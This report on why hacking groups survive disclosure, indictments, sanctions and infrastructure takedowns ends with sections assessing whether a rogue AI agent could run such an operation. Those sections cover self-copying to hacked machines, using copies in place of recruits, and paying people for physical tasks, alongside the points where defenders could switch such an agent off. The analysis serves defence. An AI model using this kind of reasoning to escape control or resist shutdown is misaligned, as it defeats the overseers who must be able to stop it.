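APT1's recognisable activity ended after 19 May 2014, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against five Chinese officers. Students at Columbia SIPA conclude that the two disclosures contributed directly to its disappearance. They doubt that China dismissed hundreds of trained people, and think other units more likely took over the staff, tools and targets. They had no record of these transfers but inferred them because China had several other experienced hacking units and APT1's targets were varied enough to share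 out.

A large state organisation can close a unit whose name has become an embarrassment and keep nearly everything of value. The indictment then puts an end to the unit's name, but the spying continues.

The most obvious rival explanation is the reorganisation of the Chinese military in 2015 and 2016, which brought its hacking units together in a new Strategic Support Force. Afterwards the military concentrated on military targets, and political and economic espionage moved to the Ministry of State Security. That could explain why APT1 never came back, but it is a poor explanation for why the group stopped, because the reorganisation came more than a year after it had stopped. The same is true of the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to conduct espionage for commercial gain.

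Other causes fit the dates better. FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese hacking as a whole had declined since mid-2014. Xi was already running a campaign against corruption, and some officers in the hacking units had been stealing for personal profit in their spare time. If groups that nobody had charged also hacked less, the cause may have been broader than the indictment. But the indictment may have alarmed those groups too, as Mandiant's report had done a year earlier, so the dates alone don't show what caused the decline.

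Theft of trade secrets continued. APT10, which worked for the Ministry of State Security, began its largest campaign in 2014, the year APT1 vanished. It broke into managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other firms, and used the providers' access to enter their clients' networks. The accounting firm PwC and BAE Systems exposed the campaign in April 2017 under the name Cloud Hopper.

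APT10's disappearance looks much less convincing than it did in 2020. The students wrote that all recognisable activity by the group stopped after prosecutors charged two of its members in December 2018. But the last intrusions they could date had ended in September, three months before the charges, though some of the group's tools remained in use until the end of the year.

By then APT10 had also become harder to track. According to BAE's analysis, it responded to the Cloud Hopper report by separating its campaigns, using different tools, targets and infrastructure for each. When a group's intrusions have so little in common, the group can seem to shrink or disappear while doing as much as before.

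Then one of its old programs, a backdoor called ANEL, came back. Researchers had seen only APT10 use it, and they believed the group had abandoned it around the end of 2018. ESET's *Operation AkaiRyū* describes attacks with ANEL in 2024 on a research institute in Japan and a diplomatic institute in Central Europe. Trend Micro also dates its return to about June 2024. The last version from 2018 was 5.5.0, and the first from 2024 was 5.5.4. APT10 used to update the program every few months, so the small difference suggests that work on it stopped for years and then resumed.

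The attackers in 2024 belonged to MirrorFace, a group that had been active since at least 2019 and mostly spied on Japanese organisations, as APT10 had. Its earlier backdoor, LODEINFO, appeared in 2019 and was apparently the successor to ANEL. After seeing ANEL in use again, ESET reclassified MirrorFace as part of APT10. Several other companies had already done so, though some analysts still considered the connection only possible.

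It is more likely that part of APT10 continued than that the indictment ended the group, because somebody kept ANEL's source code for more than five years and knew how to develop it further, and because MirrorFace has similar targets. But the students also raise the possibility that Chinese groups share a central supplier of malware, in which case MirrorFace might have received ANEL from the supplier without employing anyone from APT10.

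An Iranian case follows the same pattern. A group called Operation Cleaver stopped operating after a company published a report on it in late 2014. According to BAE, the leading theory, which it had not confirmed, is that the members dispersed, spent almost a year reorganising and retooling, and returned in autumn 2015 as OilRig, also known as APT34. If the theory is right, one of the few groups that a single report seemed to have shut down later kept operating through at least 25 disclosures.

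### COLDRIVER and BlueNoroff

More recent cases show little sign that disclosure has become effective again. COLDRIVER is a Russian state-sponsored group that spies on prominent people in campaigning organisations, policy advisers and dissidents. For years it mainly tricked them into giving up their passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Coldriver Hackers Deploy New 'NoRobot' Malware* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the group in December 2023 for a campaign to interfere in British politics. In January 2024 Google found that the group had started to use malware as well, so the public accusation had evidently not made it retreat.

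In May 2025 Google exposed LOSTKEYS, a program COLDRIVER had used to steal information. Google's *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that the group had new malware in operation five days later. By October Google had not seen LOSTKEYS again. The group had replaced it with three programs, and The Record quotes Google as saying that the group was using new malware "more aggressively than any previous campaigns".

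COLDRIVER took only five days to put replacement programs into use, but Google did not know how long they had been in development. Google had seen LOSTKEYS in attacks between January and March, so the group may already have been preparing to drop it when Google published in May. The 26 days that APT29 needed in 2014 were the time it took to change an existing program after a report, so comparing the two figures would not show that groups have become five times faster.

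BlueNoroff, a branch of Lazarus that specialises in stealing money, kept operating after it was exposed and sanctioned. Kaspersky described its tools and methods in April 2017, and the United States sanctioned Lazarus and its branches in September 2019. According to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), in the first half of 2026 BlueNoroff took over the account of the developer who maintains Axios, a component that programmers build into their own software, and used the account to distribute a remote-access program. Programmers download Axios more than 100 million times a week.

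The name was therefore still in use about nine years after the group was first exposed in detail. The people doing the work may have changed, as they may in any long-lived intelligence unit. Sanctions may even have given North Korea more reason to steal, because the thefts bring in money it finds hard to earn legally. TrendAI also attributes the theft of $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency platform, to a group that was probably working in North Korea's interest.

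### What would have happened anyway?

Nobody can observe what a group would have done if it had not been exposed. A proper study would compare similar groups that researchers exposed with ones they knew about but left alone, and no such comparison exists. Companies and governments choose whom to expose and when, often after a campaign has finished or when the victims are ready to remove the intruders.

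The Cloud Hopper report shows how hard it is to separate the effect of exposing a group from the effect of removing it from its victims' networks. PwC gave victims and other security companies advance notice of the report, and they used the time to prepare to regain control of the affected networks. APT10 then lost several weeks, but it would probably have lost much of that time from the removal alone, even if PwC had published nothing.

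Campaigns also end for reasons other than exposure. The survey by Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found that many last only a few months, so some will end shortly after a report by coincidence. Cobalt seemed to alternate between activity and rest roughly every two months. Lazarus was quiet for a period between 2012 and 2013, which the students thought more likely reflected politics or reorganisation in North Korea than any disclosure. A gap of eight to ten weeks after a report is similar to gaps that occur without one.

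The students recognised this problem with APT29, which went quiet after the security company F-Secure published a long report on it in September 2015. They reasonably decided that this was probably chance, because several of the group's other campaigns were ending at about that time and similar reports had made no difference. But they were more willing to attribute the pauses of APT28 and APT34 to disclosure, although the evidence for that is also mostly timing.

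Changes in a group's tools are just as hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026 TrendAI found that Turla, another Russian group, had redesigned its main malware. Only one hacked computer in each network now contacts the attackers, which makes the malware harder to detect and shut down. TrendAI does not link the redesign to any particular exposure. If a company had published a report on Turla a few weeks earlier, the redesign would have looked like a response to it.

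A lack of reported activity is the weakest evidence that a group has stopped. The students measured activity by what companies and governments had published, and they warned that a group with no known campaigns might still be operating. In October 2019 ESET reported that APT29, which had seemed to fade away after early 2017, had been working all along with undetected malware, some of it in use since 2016.

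It happened again while the students were finishing their research. They interviewed people in March and the first half of April 2020, while SolarWinds was unwittingly sending out the first updates that contained APT29's backdoor.

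## How is the work divided inside a hacking group, and could AI agents do all of it?

APT29 had new malware ready before each report appeared, so some members must have been building tools while others ran its campaigns. Much of a group's resilience comes from this division of work. An AI agent could match that resilience only by doing all the necessary jobs itself or finding others to do them.

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) lists five things a government needs for offensive hacking: people, exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control), tools, infrastructure and organisation. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, and Smeets thinks few observers appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes.

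People come first on his list, and many of them are not hackers. A cyber force needs people to find flaws and to write, test and operate the tools, but it also has staff who register accounts, choose targets, give legal advice and analyse the information collected. Other analysts know the target country well enough to predict how people there will react. Some work has to happen on site. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, depended partly on information from a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic.

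Smeets also divides infrastructure into two kinds. Control infrastructure consists of the domains, email accounts and command-and-control servers used in an operation, and attackers usually abandon it if the operation fails. Preparatory infrastructure includes databases of possible targets and practice networks for training and testing, and attackers rarely discard it. A takedown mostly affects control infrastructure, so a group can lose every server it used in an operation and still have its target databases and practice networks.

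Organisation coordinates the group's other parts. According to *No Shortcuts*, American University's review of Smeets's book, a good structure pools knowledge and resources, but poor organisation can make it harder to distinguish military operations from espionage and make exposure more likely.

Smeets's examples are mature agencies, so they do not prove that a smaller team would fail without all these staff. Some of the jobs, such as lawyer and press officer, exist only because governments answer to laws and voters, and an outlaw would not need them.

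### Jobs in two military units

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) estimated that the Chinese group had at least dozens of operators, and possibly hundreds, because it ran more than 1,000 servers. Mandiant reasoned that these operators would need linguists, malware authors and industry experts who could turn officials' requests into tasks. Others would have to deliver the stolen material, maintain the computers and handle money, buildings and shipping.

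Mandiant inferred most of these jobs from the scale of the operation. The only individuals it could observe were three online personas. One registered domains and wrote malware, another used a Shanghai phone number to register dozens of email accounts, and the third wrote malware that other groups also used.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) describes the jobs inside APT28 in more detail. It charges 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the hacking of Democratic Party organisations in 2016. One department of Unit 26165 sent deceptive emails and broke into networks. Another developed a program called X-Agent. One officer wrote and customised it, a colleague helped test it before use, and a third monitored it on the hacked computers. A department of a separate unit managed servers and social media accounts, which the GRU used to publish stolen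 documents.

This arrangement helped the intruders when the victims found them, because the developers had already made more than one version of X-Agent and the intruders did not have to write a new program on the spot. In May 2016 the Democratic National Committee and the party's congressional campaign committee hired a security company, and one GRU officer looked up what the company had published about X-Agent. After the company disabled the program on the campaign committee's network, the intruders tried for more than seven hours to reconnect to it and failed. But a Linux version stayed on the national committee's network until about October, and in September the intruders also reached computers that that committee rented from a cloud provider.

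Some GRU officers had to travel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that when remote hacking failed, or yielded accounts without the right access, a team flew to the target. In 2016, team members went to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne to break into wireless networks that anti-doping officials were using. Colleagues in Russia helped remotely and then took over the access. In April 2018, four officers went to The Hague on diplomatic passports to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but Dutch military intelligence stopped them.

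### Contractors and criminal employers

i-Soon, a Chinese company, did similar work for paying clients. In February 2024 somebody published more than 570 of its internal files, images and chat messages. Specialists who reviewed them for KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) believed they were genuine.

The leaked i-Soon files include a sales presentation that advertises hacking teams with more than 70 people in total. According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, the company divided them into a research team, three intrusion teams and a support team. For each job, i-Soon agreed the targets with the client, assembled a team and chose or built its tools. It also offered technical help after delivering the data. The staff numbers in the presentation are advertising claims, but the U.S. Department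 of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which charges eight people from i-Soon and two Chinese police officers, says the company had over 100 employees at times. The eight i-Soon defendants include a chief executive, a chief operating officer, a sales director and the head of an infrastructure team.

i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. It charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if the client wanted the contents analysed. Sometimes it hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. BfV found a chat in which staff offered clients material about NATO's secretary general, and the clients weren't interested.

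BfV describes low and stagnant wages, fierce competition and trouble finding qualified people, whom i-Soon tried to attract through universities and hacking contests. Firms of this kind also pass work to subcontractors that specialise in malware, hardware or infrastructure. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes staff directories and project sheets from another Chinese security company that did offensive work.

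Conti, a Russian-speaking gang that extorted money by encrypting its victims' files, had a similar structure, though it was not a government contractor. Its internal chats, leaked in 2022, show separate groups of programmers, testers, administrators and intruders, along with recruiters who hired through ordinary job sites. Many employees earned a salary of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month. They mostly knew their managers by nicknames, and some recruits did not realise at first that they were working for criminals.

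A group can also outsource a whole stage of an intrusion. Criminals called access brokers break into networks and sell access to them, and the World Economic Forum's *AI agents* lists these brokers among the reasons attackers often don't need advanced methods. The BfV found i-Soon staff discussing the rising price of black-market logins for the FBI's networks.

State-backed groups also share access with each other. In *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord (2026) describe Chinese groups that break into an organisation and then let another group use their access. The paper calls this arrangement "Premier Pass-as-a-Service". The evidence includes incidents in which two groups were active in the same session. The paper also suggests that some Chinese groups that seem to have gone quiet may have moved to this model.

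### RAND's five levels

In 2024, the American research institute RAND published a scale of attackers' "operational capacity" (OC) in a study of how to protect AI weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to protecting AI companies' research methods.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | What the attacker already has | Typical attackers |
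|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure | Well-known criminal gangs; also insiders, who have access instead |
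| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

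The scale rates single operations and names types of attacker, so placing particular groups on it takes some inference. Conti belongs at OC3 with the other big gangs. i-Soon had far more than ten employees, but it charged at most $75,000 for hacking an inbox, which would not pay ten professionals for several months, so an ordinary job was probably nearer OC2. APT1 had the staff and state support of OC4, but it spread them across at least 141 organisations over seven years, often dozens at once, which suggests that a typical intrusion needed only a few people.

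The SolarWinds operation probably belongs at OC4. The 2023 study's guess of 64,000 hours is about 32 person-years, which falls between OC3 (roughly five) and OC4 (roughly 100), and the SVR had state resources. If the technology executives' doubtful figure of 1,000 engineers were right, the operation would probably belong at OC5.

The budgets can mislead because a state agency pays for much of its ability in advance. RAND notes that each additional operation costs such an agency far less than it would cost a newcomer who had to develop everything first. Smeets reports that APT28 spent a little over $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 American election. That is less than a tenth of the OC3 budget, but it excludes the cost of X-Agent and the officers' salaries.

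### Which jobs could AI agents do?

AI agents have already done much of the operators' work, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 and in the worm trials of 2026. Lee and colleagues date the first practical use of language models inside active malware to 2025. An agent that copies itself to a hacked machine and gets the copy running also does a system administrator's job.

Language models are well suited to the work of APT1's linguists and researchers. Mandiant saw the group take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months, far more than a team of translators could read. Models also help write deceptive messages. According to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, quoted by the World Economic Forum, the share of malicious emails written with AI help doubled from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent in two years.

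There is less evidence that AI agents could handle management. Managers have to decide which targets are worth months of effort, when to stay quiet and when to give up. Smeets points out that even a perfectly executed operation can achieve nothing if nobody has worked out its purpose. An agent can draw up plans and give tasks to its copies, but short trials do not test whether it would keep to a sensible plan for a year while defenders tried to mislead it.

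A rogue AI agent would not need to fill some of the roles at i-Soon. It would have no client, so it could do without a sales director or anyone who turns officials' requests into tasks. If its only goal is to keep running, it may not need to analyse much stolen material either.

AI agents can't do the parts of the work that require a person on site, such as the GRU team's trip to Rio or posing as a mechanic in an Iranian nuclear plant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an AI company's methods. Nine involve unauthorised physical access, which ranges from reading a screen over somebody's shoulder to an armed break-in, and a few of the other 35 also need somebody nearby. An attacker without a body therefore loses some options against well-guarded targets but keeps most of the 44.

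Other jobs need a legal identity. The APT1 member who registered email accounts gave a phone number, the officers in The Hague carried diplomatic passports, and i-Soon could sign contracts because it was a registered company. An agent could use stolen or invented identities for small purchases, but it would find it much harder to obtain something like the fibre-optic lines that state-owned China Telecom provided for APT1's unit in the name of national defence.

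It is harder to judge whether an AI agent could have trusted contacts. Chinese groups that share access presumably have some reason to trust each other, perhaps because they serve the same government, and a rogue agent would have no such sponsor to vouch for it. But Conti suggests that people will work for a manager they know only by a nickname in a chat. An AI agent could be that manager and pay people to do the jobs that require a physical presence or a passport, though any of them could cheat the agent or go to the police.

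### Copies instead of recruits

The ability to copy AI agents might more than make up for these gaps. i-Soon struggled to find qualified people, and any it trained could leave. One of the intruders in the US Department of Justice's indictment had left the company by May 2018, when he allegedly tried to break into email accounts at the US Department of Commerce. A new copy of an AI agent needs no salary, won't resign, and has all the original's skills as soon as it is running.

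An operation might need far fewer agents than people, because agents can work day and night. The hundred people in an OC4 operation supply 200,000 hours of work a year if each works 2,000. An agent that runs day and night supplies 8,760, so 23 copies working at human speed would match the hundred people if the copies had the same range of skills and enough chips to run on.

RAND's table covers more than labour, however. An OC4 attacker also has vast infrastructure and a government that can provide legal cover and intercept communications. Copies of an agent could build some of the infrastructure in time, but they can't give themselves legal cover. A rogue agent might therefore have the workforce of a leading intelligence service but no more legal protection than a gang.

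Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five testers check a program, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are identical copies that reason in the same way, the chance is still one in five. Real teams fall between these extremes, because people with the same training share some blind spots, and copies can behave differently if they have different instructions or information.

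Defenders could take advantage of this. WannaCry's copies all stopped for the same reason, and a false clue that deceives one copy of an AI agent may deceive many others. If defenders have the same weights, because the model is public or its developer is helping them, they can test deceptions on their own copy until one works, which they couldn't do with APT28's officers.

An agent can reduce the problem by learning from its failures and sharing the lessons with its copies. Human groups do this too. i-Soon gave its staff written rules for deceptive emails, and the first rule repeated the same prohibition three times. But the copies have to communicate to share what they learn, and defenders who capture one may find what the others know. APT29 kept separate infrastructure for each victim, which limited that kind of damage but took more work.

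Using several different models would further reduce the shared blind spots, but the agent would need the weights of each model and enough compute to run them all. The other models might not share its goals, so it would have to manage them much as a human group manages its staff.

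## What must attackers buy or rent, and who can cut them off?

Hacking groups do most of their work on machines that belong to somebody else. Even APT1, which had its own fibre-optic lines in Shanghai, needed servers and domain names abroad, because defenders could easily have traced attacks straight from its offices. Defenders can hurt a group without arresting anyone, because the companies that supply servers and domain names can refuse a customer, and courts or governments can sometimes force them to.

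| Service | What attackers use it for | Who sells it | Usual checks on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Command-and-control servers, storage for malware and stolen data | Data-centre companies, their resellers, and hosts that cater to criminals | Payment and contact details; often nothing at hosts that cater to criminals |
| Domain names | Deceptive websites, addresses for malware to contact | Registrars and their resellers | Contact details, often poorly verified |
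| Relays and proxies | Hiding where traffic comes from | Proxy companies and their resellers; some groups hack routers instead | Weak, and weaker at resellers |
| Payment | Paying for everything else, cashing in stolen money | Cryptocurrency exchanges | Identity documents at licensed exchanges |
| Attack software | Controlling hacked computers | Companies that supply professional security testers | Vetting by the seller, which pirated copies bypass |
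| AI models | Writing code and messages, carrying out parts of an intrusion | AI companies and cloud providers | Payment and contact details; identity documents for some models |

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Ordinary hosting companies usually remove a customer whose servers attack other people, but "bulletproof" hosts promise not to. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide written with agencies in five other countries, uses the term for companies that knowingly lease infrastructure to cybercriminals and do not deal in good faith with court orders or victims' complaints. More and more of these hosts resell machines from legitimate providers, who may not know what is running on them.

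In 2025 Western governments tried to put several such hosts out of business with sanctions. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, American sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign firms that keep serving the company also risk penalties.

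Zservers, a host in the Russian city of Barnaul, had supported the LockBit extortion gang. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on 11 February 2025, according to Paganini's *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* (2025). Police in Amsterdam seized 127 of its servers within days. Techzine's *Dutch police capture 127 bulletproof cybercrime servers* (2025) reports that they had already spent two years preparing, which let them act so soon after the sanctions.

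Aeza, a hosting company in St Petersburg, got around its sanctions much faster than governments could extend them. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. Within 24 hours, Aeza had started moving its American IP addresses to a Serbian organisation registered only hours after the announcement (Recorded Future, 2025). On 3 July a British company called Hypercore appeared, with infrastructure directly linked to Aeza. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, about 20 weeks later. The same measures covered the Serbian organisation and another front company in Uzbekistan, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

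Aeza had also survived the arrest of two of its three main owners. Russian police detained them in April 2025 over an illegal drug market that the company hosted, and the third owner took over management. Russia's tolerance of hackers evidently does not extend to every kind of crime.

On 19 November 2025 the three governments that had sanctioned Zservers also sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host. Its director had been in the business for almost a decade, according to the British National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. The agency predicted that the sanctions would hinder Media Land's criminal customers. Aeza's history gives reason to doubt that sanctions alone can do this, at least while the company's managers remain in Russia.

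### Stark Industries, before and after a raid

The hosting business Stark Industries went through both sanctions and a police seizure, which allows a rough comparison of the two. Two Moldovan brothers set it up in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* links its infrastructure to criminals and to state-sponsored operations by Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

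The European Union sanctioned Stark and the brothers on 20 May 2025. Journalists had reported the plan 12 days earlier from a leaked document, and Stark may have known before that. Most of its Russian address ranges had moved to a new Moscow company in mid-April. Nine days after the sanctions, Stark's parent company announced that it had ceased to exist and that a new brand, THE.Hosting, had taken over its assets. The Dutch company behind the brand, WorkTitans, presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", partly because the EU had not sanctioned the parent company.

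They had also missed one of Stark's two main connections to the rest of the internet, a Dutch firm called MIRhosting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested the two men who ran MIRhosting and WorkTitans and seized more than 800 servers. The investigators accuse them of making resources available to sanctioned companies. MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions. Recorded Future saw Stark's address ranges begin to move to WorkTitans only on 29 May 2025, after the sanctions, though the hardware could have moved earlier.

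The raid did more damage than the sanctions had, but it did not close the network. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* uses data from the security company's decoy computers, which record attackers' probes. They logged about 20 addresses from THE.Hosting's main network on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32, the network's usual number, the day after that. Eight days after the raid, roughly a third of the address ranges ELLIO had recently seen in use had disappeared from the internet, and none had come back under another network's number. THE.Hosting's main network still announced 484 blocks of addresses.

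ELLIO's figures cover only the network's automated scans for vulnerable computers, and the company thinks at least some of these scans came from a customer unconnected with the best-known pro-Russian attacks. The seizure of 800 servers may have disrupted a spy who rented one of them much more than the totals suggest. THE.Hosting told affected customers that it could not recover their data.

### Domain names and relay networks

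A court can seize a domain name without touching the server behind it, by ordering the registry that manages the name to point it elsewhere. In October 2024 the US Department of Justice seized 41 domains from COLDRIVER, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Star Blizzard, and Microsoft took another 66 through a civil lawsuit. The group quickly registered new ones. By mid-November it was also trying a different method, inviting targets to join a WhatsApp group in order to get into their accounts. By January 2025 Microsoft and the department had taken down more than 180 of its websites. The seizures made more work for COLDRIVER and perhaps pushed it to change its method, but they did not stop it for long.

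Relays are harder to remove because the machines often belong to innocent people. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American water, power and communications companies, sent its traffic through hundreds of hacked routers in homes and small offices. Many were Cisco and Netgear models so old that their makers no longer fixed security flaws in them. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from the American routers and cut them off from the rest of the hacked network. The operation didn't fix the routers' flaws, and restarting a router undid the FBI's protection.

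The operators immediately tried to rebuild the network. The telecommunications company Lumen saw them target about 2,100 Netgear devices in three days that December and blocked traffic to the servers they were using, and the attempt failed. In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the network was active again. Volt Typhoon therefore lost a convenient set of relays for several months, possibly longer, but anyone could still find old routers with the same flaws.

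Groups that don't want to hack routers can rent access to a residential proxy network, which passes customers' traffic through ordinary people's devices. Google disrupted one of the largest, IPIDEA, in January 2026. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 groups use the network, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Many customers then moved to a competitor, NetNut.

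NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. NetNut's network included at least two million devices, many of them smart televisions and streaming boxes whose owners had little or no idea they were taking part. On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, while Google disabled the apps that enrolled devices and the accounts NetNut used to control them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the action removed millions of devices from NetNut's pool.

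KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Alarum's shares fell by about 67 per cent in a week. The company said it would cooperate with investigators. A listed company has shareholders, bank accounts and executives who travel, so American authorities can put pressure on it in ways that would hardly affect Media Land. Even so, Google did not expect the proxy business to collapse. IPIDEA had bought capacity from its competitors and resold it under its own name after losing many of its own devices.

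### Exchanges and attack software

Cryptocurrency exchanges turn stolen or extorted coins into ordinary money. The United States sanctioned Garantex, an exchange that operated mainly from Moscow, in April 2022, but it stayed in business until March 2025. That month, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its domains and servers. Tether, which issues a digital token tied to the dollar, froze about $28 million belonging to the exchange, and Garantex suspended its services.

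Within weeks a new exchange called Grinex was taking on Garantex's customers. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August, alleging that Garantex employees had created it and had used a rouble-backed token to return funds that customers had lost access to. The freeze shows that a company that controls a currency can block money that an exchange in Moscow would not hand over. It also gave Garantex's customers a reason to use a token that Tether does not control.

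Attack software has legal buyers as well. The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program that helps security testers imitate an intruder, and vets its customers. Spies and criminals mostly use pirated copies. In June 2024 police in several countries, working with private companies, told hosting providers about 690 IP addresses that were running pirated copies, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, after repeated legal action and complaints to hosts.

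That is one of the better results for any of these services, though Fortra was measuring the success of its own campaign. Attackers also had alternatives such as Sliver, a free program that Recorded Future found on the same host as Cobalt Strike in 2025. If attackers switch to Sliver, there will be fewer pirated copies of Cobalt Strike but just as many intrusions.

### Why the services come back

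A simple model explains why a large seizure can have a small lasting effect. If a group sets up R servers a week and each lasts L weeks on average, the number it has working at any time settles at

S = R × L

Suppose the group sets up 10 servers a week and each lasts 20 weeks, so that it has 200 at a time. If police seize all 200 but change nothing else, the group will have 200 again after 20 weeks. If hosts instead start removing the servers after two weeks, the group will have only about 20 at a time. Fortra's campaign worked partly in this way, by continually shortening the time between finding a pirated copy and getting it removed.

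R stays high because replacements are cheap and many companies sell them. A bulletproof host can get a new network number in two to five business days, according to CISA, and move its old addresses to it. Defenders who blocked the old number then have to find the new one. Blocking more broadly would cut off innocent customers, because such hosts often spread their machines across several networks that also carry legitimate traffic.

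Resellers make it harder to know whom to block. Proxyway reports that customers could use NetNut without giving a real name, and that its resellers were even less careful. Google believes many popular proxy brands were selling NetNut's network under their own names. A customer who lost access to one brand could therefore buy the same relays from another.

Some countries won't act on foreign complaints, and even in countries that cooperate, a company may do no more than the law requires. After a British provider dropped Aeza in 2024, Aeza turned to aurologic, a German company. When Recorded Future examined Aeza's address ranges in late 2025, about half of them reached the internet through aurologic. Aurologic's chief executive said that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer, and that aurologic received few complaints and followed German law.

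Aurologic also carried all the traffic of two other hosts with very high concentrations of malware. Companies that carry a host's traffic can do more than a victim who complains to the host, because the host needs somebody to connect it to the internet. But when the British provider acted alone, Aeza changed supplier.

Coordinated action makes it harder to replace a lost provider. Google concluded from IPIDEA's recovery that it would have to target several connected proxy providers at once for lasting disruption, because each can buy capacity from the others. CISA similarly wants internet providers to agree on a common code of conduct and write it into the contracts under which they carry each other's traffic. A host expelled by one provider would then have trouble finding another.

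Customer identity checks reduce R. CISA recommends that providers ask for proof of identity and bank details, and test whether a new customer's contact details work. An intelligence service that can issue its own passports, or a criminal with a convincing stolen identity, can still pass these checks, but every replacement server then uses up an identity, and identities take longer to obtain than servers. The checks also burden honest customers, which is one reason a company that competes on price and convenience may not want to be the first to introduce them.

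### Accounts with AI providers

Accounts with AI companies are a newer dependency. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, including APT28. The groups had used the models for research, translation and help with programming, all of which they could do in other ways, so losing the accounts probably delayed them very little. A ban disrupts a campaign more if it relies on the model for most of its work, like the one Anthropic detected in 2025.

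An AI company can notice abuse more easily than most hosting companies can. A host usually sees little of what a customer does inside a rented server. An AI company processes every request on its own machines, so it can check requests for signs of an intrusion, within the limits of its privacy promises. When it closes an account, every program using that account immediately loses access to the model, wherever the program is running.

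The person behind a closed account can open another, go to a competing company or steal access from a legitimate customer. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide an official identity document to use some of its more advanced models through its programming interface, and it limited how often one document could be used. Checking customers' identities doesn't stop someone from stealing their access, although a customer may notice the bill. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen keys to get into its AI service and sold that access to others.

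None of this affects a group that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers. It has no account to lose, and the developer cannot take the file back. The group may have to accept a weaker model, and it has to find the compute itself.

### Losing servers and losing compute

A human group that loses its servers still has its people, who can take a month to choose a new host. COLDRIVER and the operators of Volt Typhoon's router network both recovered this way.

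An AI agent does its planning on the machines that run the model, so if it loses all of them, it stops and cannot look for replacements. In the formula above, a human group keeps setting up R servers a week even when S falls to zero. For an agent with no human helpers, R depends on how many copies are working, so if S reaches zero for the machines that run the model, R also becomes zero.

This makes simultaneous action much more important against an agent than against people. If an agent runs on 100 machines, seizing all of them may end the operation, but if defenders seize only 95, the other five may rebuild the rest, perhaps faster than a human group could. Defenders therefore have to find every machine within a short time. The Dutch raid on WorkTitans left most of the network's addresses in use, even though investigators had the owners, the data centres and a court system on their side.

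Who can switch the agent off depends on where its model runs. If the agent uses a model through an account with a provider, the provider can stop it by closing the account. The software around the model may still be running on a rented server, but without the model it can only follow fixed instructions, like scripted malware. The agent might continue if it had a second account or could reach another company's model, so a ban works best when providers share what they know.

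If the agent has its own copy of the weights, the developer can't stop it by closing an account. The owner of the machines it runs on can still switch them off, if they know what the machines are running and are willing to act. An agent on hacked computers depends on the victims not noticing the use of their expensive chips. An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on machines owned outright by someone willing to help it, because somebody has to find that person first.

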